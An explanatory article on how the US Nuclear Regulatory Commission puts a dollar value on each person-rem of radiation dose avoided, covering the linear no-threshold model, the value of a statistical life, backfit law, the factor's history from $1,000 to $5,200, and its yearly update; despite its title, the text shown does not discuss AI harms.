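# How the NRC puts a dollar value on radiation dose, and whether AI harms can be valued the same way

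## What a person-rem is and why the NRC needs a price for it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors and regulates other civilian uses of radioactive material. Many of the safety improvements it considers would cost a plant's owner money and reduce people's exposure to radiation. The cost is in dollars and the benefit is in units of dose, so the NRC compares them using a conversion factor, a dollar value for each "person-rem" of dose avoided. The NRC set the present factor in 2022, in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. Adjusted for later inflation and income growth, the factor is $7,300 in 2025 dollars, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page.

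The NRC calculates the factor by multiplying the number of fatal cancers it expects from each person-rem by the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.

### The rem and the person-rem

Radiation deposits energy in the body, and some kinds do more damage than others for the same energy. The rem is a unit of dose that accounts for this difference. It measures dose equivalent, which a National Academies glossary defines as the absorbed dose multiplied by modifying factors that put all types of radiation on a common scale. Since 1991 the NRC's standards have also used "effective dose", which applies further corrections so that exposure of a few organs can be compared with exposure of the whole body.

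One rem is a large dose by everyday standards. A chest X-ray delivers about 0.01 rem, and the legal limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem a year, according to Fortune (2026). Natural background radiation gives the average American about 0.1 rem a year, and the National Research Council's *Glossary* puts indoor radon at a further 0.2 rem. The limit for nuclear workers is 5 rem a year.

A safety measure at a power plant usually affects many people, each by a small amount, so the NRC works with collective dose. The NRC's *Collective dose* entry defines this as the sum of the doses that a specified population receives from a specified source in a given period. To calculate it, an analyst divides the population into groups, multiplies the average dose in each group by the number of people in it, and adds up the results:

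collective dose = (average dose in group 1 × people in group 1) + (average dose in group 2 × people in group 2) + …

The unit is the person-rem, which older documents call the man-rem. A total of 100 person-rem could mean 1,000 people with 0.1 rem each, 20 workers who have each reached the annual limit of 5 rem, or 100,000 people with 0.001 rem each. Because the total does not distinguish these cases, ICRPaedia's *Collective effective dose* advises anyone who quotes a collective dose to also give the time period and the number of people.

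### Why the NRC adds small doses together

Treating those three cases as equal makes sense only under a particular view of how radiation causes harm. Radiation protection distinguishes two kinds of effect. Tissue, or deterministic, effects occur when radiation kills enough cells to impair an organ or a patch of skin. They do not appear below a threshold dose, so a regulator can prevent them by setting a limit under that threshold. Chance, or stochastic, effects are mainly cancers. A larger dose makes them more likely but no more severe.

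For chance effects, the NRC relies on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. This is why doses can be added together. If each rem raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by a fixed amount *k*, a dose of *d* rem adds a risk of *k* × *d*. The expected number of deaths from the radiation in a population is the sum of these individual risks. Because *k* is the same for everyone, that sum equals *k* times the collective dose, however the dose is spread. The NRC's value for *k*, its risk coefficient, is 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, which it takes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

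A single dollar value per person-rem requires something very close to the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. If doses under 1 rem did no harm, sparing 1,000 people 0.1 rem each would typically prevent no cancers, while sparing 20 workers 5 rem each might still prevent some. Both avert 100 person-rem, so a single dollar value would treat them as equally beneficial.

The model is well supported at high doses, but there is little evidence for it at low ones. In its July 2026 proposal to revise its radiation standards, the NRC cites the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, on the long-running study of atomic bomb survivors. Among the survivors, the risk from solid cancers rises in proportion to dose down to about 10 rad, which for gamma rays is about 10 rem. Below that level, any effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in cancer rates.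 About 200 of every 1,000 Americans die of solid cancers, and in a group that size chance alone can easily change the number by a dozen in either direction. If each of those 1,000 people received an extra 0.1 rem, the LNT model predicts 0.058 additional deaths, which is too few for any study of the group to detect.

The choice of a linear model has always been partly a policy decision. When the Commission adopted its present standards in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether these effects occur at very low doses or, if they do, whether they are proportional to dose. It chose the linear no-threshold (LNT) model because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. The 2026 proposal keeps a linear model because the NRC found no alternative with scientific consensus, though the agency now disputes how regulators and plant operators have applied the model to very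 small doses.

The conversion factor covers chance effects only. NRC analysts may not use it for tissue damage, or for a dose high enough to kill someone soon after exposure. The agency expects such cases to be very rare in its rulemaking and would deal with each one separately.

### What the value of a statistical life means

The NRC converts expected deaths to dollars using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.0 million in 2014 dollars. A VSL describes how much people will pay to slightly reduce a small risk of death, and the NRC stresses that it is not the worth of a person. Economists infer the amount largely from the extra wages that workers receive in more dangerous jobs.

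The NRC borrows an example from the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. If a measure lowers the annual risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people, it saves two "statistical lives" a year, although nobody can say, before or afterwards, which two people would have died. A reduction of one in ten million for each of 20 million people also saves two statistical lives a year.

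A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.0 million means that each person would pay $9 to reduce their risk of death by one in a million. If two million people each paid that amount, they would spend $18 million and avoid two expected deaths, or $9 million per death. This does not mean that one of them would accept $9 million in exchange for certain death, or that a rescue party should spend at most $9 million to save an identified trapped miner. The budget office tells agencies that the VSL does not apply to identifiable individuals or to very large reductions in one person's risk. Because people kept misunderstanding this, the EPA recommended renaming the measure "value of risk reduction", and its Science Advisory Board endorsed the change in 2011.

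The NRC's ordinary use of the VSL fits the VSL's limits fairly well. Sparing someone 0.1 rem reduces their risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 17,000. That reduction is far larger than one in a million but still small, and the people who benefit are not identified individuals. The NRC refuses to apply the factor to a dose that would kill a person within weeks, which is consistent with its view that it should not put a monetary value on any single individual's life.

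### A worked example

Suppose a change to a plant would spare each of 1,000 people a dose of 0.1 rem, about the annual limit for a member of the public.

1. The collective dose avoided is 1,000 × 0.1 rem = 100 person-rem.
2. At 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, the change avoids 100 × 0.00058 = 0.058 expected deaths.
3. At $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is 100 × $5,200 = $520,000, in 2014 dollars.

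Multiplying 0.058 by $9.0 million gives $522,000. The small difference is because the NRC rounds the factor to two significant figures. At the updated factor of $7,300 per person-rem, the same benefit is worth $730,000 in 2025 dollars.

An expected 0.058 deaths avoided means about 17 changes of this size would together avoid one death on average. The benefit is $520 for each of the 1,000 people. If the change had no effect other than reducing dose, it would be worth making for $300,000 but not for $2 million.

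### The two legal levels of safety

The NRC is legally barred from running this calculation on some safety measures. The Atomic Energy Act, the statute that governs civilian nuclear power, gives the agency two powers. Under section 182(a), it must ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Section 161 allows it to set further standards to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether the NRC may take cost into account under either power.

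The dispute concerned "backfits", new requirements that the NRC imposes on a plant or design it has already approved. A 1970 rule allowed the Commission to order a backfit if it would bring substantial additional protection. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island faulted the rule for not requiring the NRC to review systematically whether older plants needed improvement. Others, including the head of the NRC's regulatory reform task force, complained that indiscriminate backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the Commission adopted a new rule that also required the added protection to justify the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act forbade the NRC ever to consider cost when deciding on a backfit.

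The court rejected that argument but still struck down the rule. It read the Act as barring the NRC from considering economic cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or enforces that standard against a particular plant. When the NRC requires safety beyond that level, it may consider cost, "even to the extent of conducting strict cost-benefit analyses". The 1985 rule failed because of how the Commission had explained it. The NRC accepted that a plant could not avoid the existing standard by citing cost. But it had told the court that before tightening the standard, it would ask whether the benefits justified the costs to plant owners.

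For the lower tier, Judge Abner Mikva's majority opinion relied on the wording of section 182(a), which mentions health and safety but not cost. Congress had required cost-benefit analysis in other laws as early as 1936, so it could have done so here. Mikva also cited a 1961 Supreme Court case in which the justices indicated that money already spent on building a reactor could not influence the decision to license it. He conceded that the holding was narrower than the principle he took from it. The NRC's predecessor had reasoned in 1973 that a plant is no safer because people need its electricity. For the upper tier, the opinion reasoned that since the Commission does not have to use its section 161 power at all, it may use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to use it.

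One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, would not join the discussion of section 182(a) because the parties did not dispute its meaning. But he agreed that the NRC may go beyond adequate protection and consider cost when it does.

The court described adequate protection as an acceptable level of risk rather than zero risk, and it left the Commission to decide which safety measures that level requires. The boundary between the tiers therefore depends on the agency's judgment, which can affect a great deal of spending. Once the Commission classes a measure as necessary for adequate protection, plants must adopt it regardless of the price of a person-rem.

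The Commission rewrote the rule, section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 1988. The same court found the new version valid on its face the next year, as ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) records. Under the version in force in July 2026, in the eCFR's *Backfitting*, the Commission may require a backfit only if it finds "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety or of national security, and finds that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A cheap change with a tiny benefit can fail the first test even if its benefit in dollars exceeds its cost. The analysis can cover the risk to the public from an accidental release, radiation doses to plant employees, the cost of installation and downtime, and any new hazard from making the plant more complicated.

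Neither condition applies when the NRC acts to ensure adequate protection, or when it defines or redefines what counts as adequate. The 1985 rule was struck down over this point. Changes needed to make a plant comply with its license, existing rules or the owner's written commitments are also exempt. In these cases, cost can affect only how the plant meets the requirement. The owner is ordinarily free to choose the cheapest method, and if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost as long as the plant still meets the requirement.

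### Where the NRC uses the factor

Backfit analyses are the most contested use of the conversion factor, but the NRC also uses it in several other kinds of work, including regulatory analyses, which are written comparisons of the costs and benefits of a proposed requirement. NRC policy calls for a regulatory analysis whenever an action is likely to affect the industry's resources. The Commission considers the conclusions but is not bound by them. In both kinds of analysis, much of the dose considered comes from accidents that may never happen, so the staff estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk to the public and convert that reduction into dollars.

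A dollar value per person-rem also matters during normal operation. Reactors routinely release small amounts of radioactive liquid and gas. Once the resulting doses are down to a few millirem a year, an applicant need not add equipment to its waste treatment system if the equipment would cost more than $1,000 for each person-rem it spares the population within 50 miles. The NRC wrote that figure into the regulation in 1975 and has not changed it since. Plant operators must also keep their workers' doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and a value per person-rem helps them judge what is reasonable. Many choose a figure well above the NRC's because workers with specialized skills are scarce and expensive.

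The NRC's remaining use for the price is in environmental reviews of reactors. Since a 1989 ruling by another federal appeals court, the NRC has had to consider ways to limit the consequences of a severe accident before it grants an operating license. These include new hardware, revised procedures and better training. The staff compare the cost of each with the dollar value of the dose it would avert.

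## How the value rose from $1,000 to $5,200

All of these uses grew out of one rule on the radioactive liquid and gas that reactors release in normal operation. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, held a hearing on how far reactors should have to cut these releases. The NRC took over civilian nuclear regulation in January 1975 and issued the rule that spring, as Appendix I to Part 50 of its regulations.

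The Commission wanted the rule to include a cost-benefit test, so it needed a dollar value for dose. Published studies in the hearing record valued a person-rem at anywhere from $10 to $980. As the NRC recounted in 1995, the Commission found no consensus in the record or elsewhere, and it observed that the choice also involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values that are difficult to quantify". It said the record gave no adequate basis for choosing a specific amount, and it adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. That was slightly above the highest published estimate, but the Commission did not present it as derived from any of the studies.

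Appendix I lets an applicant argue that a value below $1,000 suits its case, but makes no provision for a higher one. The rule sets a separate value of $1,000 for each person-rem to the thyroid, which takes up radioactive iodine. The applicant applies the cost test to proven treatment equipment one item at a time, starting with the item that gives the best return.

The NRC soon applied the interim figure beyond routine releases. After President Ford issued two executive orders encouraging agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules, the NRC instructed staff in 1977 guidelines to multiply the dose a change would avert by $1,000 "or other agreed upon value". In 1982 the agency began using the same figure to rank unresolved safety issues. A 1983 handbook recommended using a range of values, including $1,000, and staff routinely used $1,000 to put benefits in dollars.

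### The safety goals and property losses, 1983 to 1986

In May 1983 the Commission issued interim safety goals, which set targets for the risk that severe reactor accidents may add to individuals and to society. During a two-year trial, reductions in the risk to society were to be valued at $1,000 per person-rem, as one consideration among others. The Commission stated the amount in 1983 dollars and intended to adjust it for later inflation, but it did not raise the figure to make up for inflation since 1975. Consumer prices had risen by 85 percent in that time, so $1,000 in 1983 bought what $540 had bought when the Commission first chose the figure.

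Commenters proposed values from about $100 to more than $1,000, but those who wanted more than $1,000 didn't name an amount. In August 1986, the Commission removed both the $1,000 figure and the plan to adjust it for inflation from the final policy statement. Staff kept using $1,000 in their analyses.

By then, the $1,000 also had to cover more kinds of loss. Until 1985 it had represented only harm to health, mainly fatal cancers. But a serious accident would also contaminate land and buildings, and the staff needed a way to count those losses. In an October 1985 memorandum to the Commissioners, William Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations, defined the $1,000 as a surrogate for all losses outside the plant, including property. The staff then applied his interpretation in every analysis that put a dollar value on releases from such accidents.

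This lowered the dollar value placed on health without an announced reduction, because part of the same $1,000 now covered property damage. It also tied property damage to dose, even though the two can move in opposite directions. If the authorities move people out of a contaminated town, the residents receive less radiation but lose the use of their homes. Multiplying dose by a fixed amount would then show a smaller loss. The NRC acknowledged in 1995 that the broader interpretation could be "problematic".

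The staff used the $1,000 value when the courts required them to consider severe accidents in environmental reviews. For the Limerick and Comanche Peak plants, they weighed possible design changes against the dose each would avert, and looked more closely at any that came within a factor of ten of being justified. They concluded that no changes were necessary.

### The 1995 revision

The NRC reconsidered the $1,000 value in the 1990s because other estimates and methods had appeared, and because the value of the dollar and the estimated cancer risk per person-rem had changed considerably. In December 1995 it adopted $2,000 per person-rem. For the first time, the agency derived the figure by multiplying a value of a statistical life (VSL), then $3 million, by a risk coefficient, then 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem. The product is $2,190, which the NRC rounded to the nearest thousand.

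The new $2,000 value covered health effects only, and analysts had to estimate property losses separately. The NRC also began discounting the value, which means reducing a future benefit to what it is worth today. The old $1,000 had applied in full however far in the future the dose was. An anonymous commenter later calculated that, at the 7 percent discount rate in an NRC handbook, $2,000 of benefit 25 years from now counts as $368. At that rate, the new value drops below the old $1,000 for any dose more than about ten years away. The 1995 policy therefore raised the value of avoiding a dose in the near term but lowered it for accidents late in a plant's life, although analysts now added property losses on top.

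The NRC did not give the $2,000 value a base year or provide for adjusting it for inflation. If it had adjusted the $3 million VSL for consumer prices and repeated the multiplication, the rounded result would have reached $3,000 by 2001.

### From the first research to publication, 2009 to 2022

In 2009, NRC staff began studying how other federal agencies set a VSL. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan then led the NRC to examine how its rules treat property damage and other economic consequences of a large release. In August 2012, the staff proposed updating the agency's cost-benefit guidance and asked to continue work on the conversion factor. The Commission agreed in March 2013. Meanwhile, the staff kept $2,000 as the standard value and sometimes tested $4,000 as an alternative.

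The NRC published a draft in 2015 with a value of $5,100, and the staff raised it to $5,200 after public comment. On January 30, 2017, Victor McCree, then the executive director for operations, asked the Commissioners to approve the revision (McCree, 2017, *Proposed Revision to NUREG-1530*). NUREG-1530 is the NRC's report on the conversion factor. The staff had expected the Commission to finish its review early that year.

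The Commission took almost five years to decide on the conversion factor. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2017 Commission Papers* dates the decision to December 13, 2021. Neither the approval memorandum, *Revised Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2022), nor the notice that announced publication in February 2022 explains the delay. The Commission took about as long to decide some other 2017 papers, including one on protecting plants against insiders, decided in July 2021, and one on the security of radioactive sources, decided that December. It settled several others within months. The voting record does not indicate whether the Commissioners disagreed about the conversion factor or simply left it in the queue.

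### What commenters wanted changed in the 2015 draft

The staff received 11 submissions containing 38 comments. Four of the submissions came from organizations: the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association; Exelon, which operated reactors; the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank that works on regulatory economics; and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The other seven came from individuals, some anonymous.

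All four organizations questioned the risk coefficient. The draft used 5.7 in 10,000, a worldwide average from the International Commission on Radiological Protection that was meant to include nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects. The Environmental Protection Agency's coefficient for fatal cancers alone was higher, at 5.8 in 10,000. The staff acknowledged in the draft that their choice might understate the risk to Americans by as much as 30 percent. The Institute for Policy Integrity took the EPA coefficient, added an allowance for genetic effects and another 20 percent for nonfatal illness, and arrived at $6,696 per person-rem. The Union of Concerned Scientists also thought $5,100 was probably too low, and noted that the coefficient left out heart disease and other illnesses linked to radiation. The industry groups wanted the staff to show how much the choice of coefficient mattered and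 to include its uncertainty in the range of values, but they did not argue for a particular number.

In its responses, the NRC agreed that the international coefficient had caused confusion and switched to the EPA's, and the value rose by only $100. The staff reasoned that because the VSL puts a dollar value on deaths, the coefficient should count only deaths. This made the calculation consistent, but the factor no longer covers nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects, which the 1995 value had included and which now need a separate estimate.

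The industry had more success on how often the NRC should revise the factor. The draft called for a review about every five years. The Nuclear Energy Institute and Exelon objected that repeated changes to guidance would burden the agency and plant owners, and proposed basing revisions on the size of the change instead. The staff dropped the five-year schedule. Under the final policy, they review the inputs periodically and recommend new guidance if the factor would change by more than $1,000. Annual adjustments for inflation and income continue in between.

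The same two groups asked the NRC to round the factor to a single digit. They argued that the cost of complying with a proposed rule is often known only to within a factor of ten at first, so a second digit in the benefit was "window dressing". The Union of Concerned Scientists supported two digits, provided the NRC made clear that they did not imply that level of precision. The staff kept two digits because a factor rounded to the nearest thousand would stay the same for years and then jump. This is a reasonable answer, given what had happened to the $2,000 value, but the second digit does not make the estimates of cost or benefit more accurate.

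The industry also asked that the new value become mandatory only on a fixed date, and suggested January 1, 2020, to allow for delays. The staff declined and said the value would take effect as soon as the Commission approved it. It ended up taking effect almost two years after the date the industry had suggested.

Many of the individual commenters objected to the whole exercise. They asked why the factor left out medical bills and unpaid care, why a future death should count for less than a present one, and how anyone could put a price on the loss of a child. The staff answered that the VSL concerns small changes in risk, that other parts of an analysis cover the cost of illness, and that the remaining points were outside the document's scope. One commenter from an Energy Department project wanted the option of using higher values. His project used $11,000 per person-rem because it has to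 replace a worker who reaches the dose limit with someone less experienced. The staff replied that analysts should count such labor costs separately.

### The values after inflation

The consumer price index averaged 53.8 in 1975, 107.6 in 1985, 152.4 in 1995 and 236.7 in 2014. Multiplying each value by the ratio of the 2014 index to the index for its own year puts them all in 2014 dollars:

| Year of decision | Value adopted | What it covered | Value in 2014 dollars |
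|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Health effects | $4,400 |
| 1985 | $1,000 | Health effects and property outside the plant | $2,200 |
| 1995 | $2,000 | Health effects | $3,100 |
| 2022 | $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) | Fatal cancers | $5,200 |

The stated value rose more than fivefold between 1975 and 2022, but only 18 percent after inflation. In real terms, it was below its 1975 level throughout the intervening years. The 1995 revision doubled the number but left it 29 percent below the original interim figure in real terms. Inflation then eroded the $2,000. By 2021 it was worth about $1,750 in 2014 dollars, so the last revision roughly tripled the value in real terms.

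Most of the change in these figures comes from the NRC leaving a fixed dollar amount in place for decades. The annual adjustment introduced in 2022 is meant to prevent this, and it may prove more important than the $5,200 itself. The figures don't show how much Americans will pay for safety, because the 1975 value wasn't based on evidence about willingness to pay and the scope of the factor changed with each revision.

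### Why Appendix I still has the $1,000

The 1995 and 2022 revisions changed guidance, which the NRC can reissue without amending its regulations. The $1,000 value for routine releases is in the text of Appendix I, so the agency can replace it only through rulemaking. Until then, reactor license applicants under the rule and the staff who review their applications must use it. An applicant needs an exemption to use any value other than $1,000 or the lower ones the rule allows.

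When the Commission approved the $5,200, it also told the staff to start that rulemaking. The resulting draft, the NRC's *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Power Reactor Radwaste Systems*, would replace both of the 1975 values with $5,200 in 2014 dollars, adjusted each year. It would also remove the equipment prices, which are in 1975 dollars, from the accompanying guide. An applicant who uses the $1,000 with those prices gets roughly the balance the Commission intended, but one who uses it with current equipment prices is applying a value worth about a sixth of the original. The $1,000 was still in force in mid-2026, when the NRC proposed a wider revision of its radiation standards.

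A higher value would probably have changed few of the waste treatment systems already in use. The staff who assessed them told the NRC that the value would have to rise at least tenfold before decisions about those systems were worth reconsidering. The rules also do not require a plant to redo the analysis once the NRC has approved its design.

### Why the NRC reopened no past decisions

The agency also did not revisit any other decision it had made using $2,000. The NRC reasoned that the conversion factor had been one input among many, and that decision-makers had already relied more on other considerations when costs and benefits were within about a factor of five of each other. It added that whatever had raised the value of a person-rem had also raised the cost of modifying a plant, so a new calculation would usually give a similar result.

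The argument about close cases is fairly strong. The new value is 2.6 times the old one, so any proposal that would have passed only under the new value was already in the range where the staff gave the arithmetic less weight. The argument also implies that the exact dollar value of a person-rem had seldom determined a decision.

The argument about costs is weaker. Inflation between 1995 and 2014 accounts for an increase from $2,000 to about $3,100. To offset the rest of the increase to $5,200, the cost of modifying a plant would have had to rise by two-thirds after adjusting for consumer price inflation, and the NRC offered no figures showing this. The Institute for Policy Integrity also objected in its comments that new technology can raise incomes, and with them what people will pay for safety, while making compliance cheaper. It asked the NRC to apply the new factor whenever the agency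 reviews an existing rule. The staff agreed to do so in future reviews but did not commit to starting any.

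## How the $5,200 is calculated and updated

In 2014 dollars, the NRC's value of a statistical life (VSL) multiplied by its risk coefficient gives:

$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220 per person-rem

The NRC rounds the result to $5,200. It took both inputs from other agencies, and both are much less certain than the multiplication makes them look.

### Estimating a VSL from wages, purchases and surveys

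Nobody sells small reductions in the risk of death on their own, so economists infer what people would pay for them. Most estimates come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $900 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. If $900 is just enough to get a worker to take the riskier job, the implied VSL is $900 ÷ 0.0001 = $9 million. Real jobs differ in many ways, so researchers fit a statistical model, called a hedonic wage model, to try to separate the effect of risk on pay from other effects.

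The separation is never perfect. The NRC notes that many wage studies rely on Bureau of Labor Statistics data with incomplete reporting. If the data miss a fixed share of deaths, dangerous jobs look safer than they are and the extra pay per unit of risk looks too high. Random errors usually make it look too low. Researchers can also leave out other things that affect pay, such as the noise, dirt or remoteness common in dangerous jobs, and so count pay for discomfort as pay for risk. Workers who stay alert under danger may be more productive in dangerous jobs and earn more for that reason. Economists call this "coolheadedness", and it too can make the price of risk look higher than it is. Many researchers still consider wage studies the most promising source of VSL estimates.

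Consumer purchases provide a second kind of evidence, because people pay for safety equipment and pay more for houses farther from a hazard. VSLs from these studies are slightly lower than those from wages. One reason is that many purchases are all-or-nothing. Someone who buys a $40 smoke alarm might have been willing to pay $100, so the price is only the minimum the protection was worth to that buyer. People who buy a safety product may also differ from those who don't, and in several studies the researchers had to infer the price or the risk.

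Researchers can use surveys to ask about the exact risk a regulator cares about, which they can't do with data on wages or purchases. But respondents pay nothing, so they have little reason to answer carefully. They also struggle to say what a very small change in risk is worth to them, which is a serious weakness because most safety regulation produces changes that small.

Agencies often use meta-analysis, which combines many estimates statistically, so that they depend less on any one study. This averages out the studies' separate errors, but not a bias that most of them share.

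### Why the NRC averaged two agencies' values

The NRC set its VSL by averaging the Transportation Department's value, about $9.3 million in 2014 dollars, with the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's), about $8.7 million. It did no VSL research of its own because the staff reasoned that both agencies had already spent heavily on the problem and that the NRC, using the same underlying studies, would have reached similar values.

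The EPA's value began as $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, based on 21 wage studies and five surveys. The Transportation Department used nine more recent analyses to reach $9.2 million in 2013 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, the Department of Homeland Security and the Food and Drug Administration used values close to both, about $8.6 million each in 2014 dollars. The agencies rely on overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker evidence for these values than it appears. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance gave a far wider range, equivalent to $1.3 million to $13.3 million in 2014 dollars.

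The two values the NRC averaged are also not quite comparable. The EPA's value accounts for price increases since 1990 but not for growth in real income, although people pay more for safety as they get richer. The NRC updated the Transportation Department's value from 2013 to 2014 with a formula that accounts for real wage growth but omits that year's inflation of about 1.6 percent. Including inflation would have raised the average to about $9.1 million and the conversion factor to $5,300, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty in the studies.

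Federal VSLs have risen since then. The Transportation Department's guidance gives $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars, and the NRC's published factor of $7,300 in 2025 dollars implies about $12.6 million.

### Where the risk coefficient comes from

The EPA published its coefficient in 2011. The agency took models that a National Academies committee had recommended in 2006 and applied them to the American population, averaging over men and women. The coefficient's 90 percent confidence interval is 2.8 to 10 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem.

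Most of the human evidence comes from people who received large doses quickly, such as the atomic bomb survivors. Radiation seems to do less harm per rem when the dose is small or spread over time. To allow for this, the EPA divides the risk by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor", which it sets at 1.5. Without that reduction, the NRC puts the coefficient at 8.7 in 10,000. Dividing by 1.5 gives 5.8 in 10,000.

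The factor of 1.5 is a judgment, and a different choice would noticeably change the dollar value of a person-rem. The EPA earlier used a factor of 2 for every cancer except breast cancer and estimated about 5.1 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. Dividing the current 8.7 by 2 instead of 1.5 would give a coefficient of about 4.4 and lower the conversion factor from $5,200 to $3,900.

The reduction does not apply to doses above 20 rem or dose rates above 10 rem an hour. For these, the NRC tells its staff to use the higher coefficient, unless the dose is large enough to kill quickly. The staff's example is a reactor accident that instantly exposes part of the nearby population to 30 rem. Each person-rem those people receive counts as $7,800 instead of $5,200. The calculation is therefore linear within each range of doses, with a steeper slope in the higher range.

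### Why the new coefficient is lower than the old one

The table compares the 1995 calculation with the present one. Each VSL is in the dollars of its own time.

| | 1995 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL | $3.0 million | $9.0 million | 3 times as high |
| Risk coefficient | 7.3 in 10,000 | 5.8 in 10,000 | Down by a fifth |
| Product | $2,190 | $5,220 | 2.4 times as high |
| Conversion factor after rounding | $2,000 | $5,200 | 2.6 times as high |

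The higher VSL accounts for the whole increase. Part of the rise in the VSL is inflation, since $3.0 million in 1995 is about $4.7 million in 2014 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, the VSL nearly doubled.

The coefficient fell even though the estimated risk of death from radiation rose. The old figure of 7.3 covered nonfatal cancers and severe hereditary effects as well as fatal cancers. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which produced that figure, put fatal cancers alone at about 5 in 10,000, and the NRC's new estimate of the risk of death is about 16 percent higher than that.

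### The range from $2,600 to $7,800

NRC analysts use $5,200 for their main result, then repeat the calculation with $2,600 and $7,800, which are 50 percent lower and higher. If a proposal's benefits exceed its costs at one end of the range but not the other, decision-makers can see that the result depends on the dollar value assigned to a person-rem. An analyst who uses a different value has to document the reasons.

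The staff justified the range by varying one input at a time. With the coefficient fixed, the range corresponds to VSLs of $4.5 million to about $13 million, close to the Transportation Department's low and high values of $5.3 million and $13.2 million. With the VSL fixed, it corresponds to coefficients of 2.9 to 8.7 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. The low end matches the bottom of the EPA's confidence interval, but the high end is below the top of 10, which would give a factor of $9,000.

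Both inputs could be wrong in the same direction. Pairing the Transportation Department's low VSL with the bottom of the EPA's interval gives about $1,500 per person-rem, and pairing the two high values gives $13,200. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range of $2,600 to $7,800 tests only one assumption at a time, so it does not cover all the uncertainty in the factor.

### Nonfatal cancers

The $5,200 includes nothing for people who develop cancer and survive. The EPA expects about 11.6 cancers per 10,000 person-rem, and half of them are nonfatal.

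The NRC staff reviewed ways of valuing these illnesses in SECY-20-0074, an August 2020 paper to the Commission. NRC slides for a public meeting that October list several options, including the cost of treatment, jury awards and a fixed fraction of the value of avoiding a death. At the meeting, the staff recommended using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), according to the NRC's summary, *Valuing Nonfatal Cancer Risks in Cost-Benefit Analyses* (2020). A QALY is a year of life weighted by the person's health, from 1 for full health to 0 for a state as bad as death. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 count as eight QALYs.

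The staff set out the full method in the NRC's *Monetary Valuation of Nonfatal Cancer Risk for Use in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, a draft appendix to the agency's guidance on regulatory analysis. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A computer model follows a group of 50-year-olds after a cancer diagnosis. Each year some recover, some relapse and some die, at rates taken from clinical studies. The model puts the loss of quality of life at 0.89 QALYs for a case of breast cancer and 1.62 for lung cancer. The staff use the average, 1.26.
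2. The typical person in the VSL studies is about 40 and can expect another 33.2 QALYs. Dividing $9.0 million by 33.2 gives about $270,000 per QALY.
3. A nonfatal cancer therefore costs 1.26 × $270,000, or about $340,000.
4. At 5.8 nonfatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, this adds $340,000 × 0.00058, or about $200 per person-rem.

The total would be $5,400 per person-rem, with a range of $2,700 to $8,200. Nonfatal cancers are as common as fatal ones in this calculation, but they add only 4 percent because each counts for about one twenty-sixth of a death.

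The $200 is a rough figure. The staff averaged breast and lung cancer because the EPA projects that radiation poses a higher risk of these than of any other solid cancer, but a simple average of two diseases may not represent the rest. The method also treats every QALY as equally valuable, whoever gains it and however many they have left. In the NRC's collection of comments and replies on the 2015 draft, one commenter called the use of QALYs "problematic for several reasons". The staff used QALYs because there are few good studies of what people will pay to avoid nonfatal illness. HHS (2021), guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, also recommends looking for such studies first and using QALYs as a substitute if there are none.

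The draft leaves out hereditary effects because researchers have not observed any in the children of atomic bomb survivors. But a United Nations scientific committee estimated in 2001 that the hereditary risk is about a tenth of the risk of fatal cancer. If each hereditary case counted as much as a death, that would add about $520 per person-rem, more than twice what nonfatal cancers add. The draft also leaves out heart disease and cataracts, citing the EPA's view that there is no evidence that low exposures increase them.

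None of this became official. The staff sent the appendix to the Commission in February 2023 as part of NRC's *SECY-23-0016* (2023). In May 2024 the Commission let the staff withdraw the appendix and the rest of the revised guidance, and told them to revise it all to match the White House budget office's November 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis and then seek public comment again (Safford, 2024, *Staff Requirements*). In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke its 2023 guidance and reinstate the 2003 version, so the staff lost the standard they had been told to follow.

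### The yearly update

Each year the NRC adjusts the factor for inflation and for growth in income:

factor this year = $5,200 × (price index this year ÷ 236.736) × (weekly earnings this year ÷ $791)^0.5

The price index is the consumer price index for urban consumers, and weekly earnings are the median for full-time workers. Their 2014 values are 236.736 and $791.

The exponent of 0.5 is the income elasticity, which means that a 10 percent rise in income raises the amount people will pay for safety by about 5 percent. The NRC took the value from an EPA review that found elasticities from 0.08 to 1.0, with an average of about 0.5.

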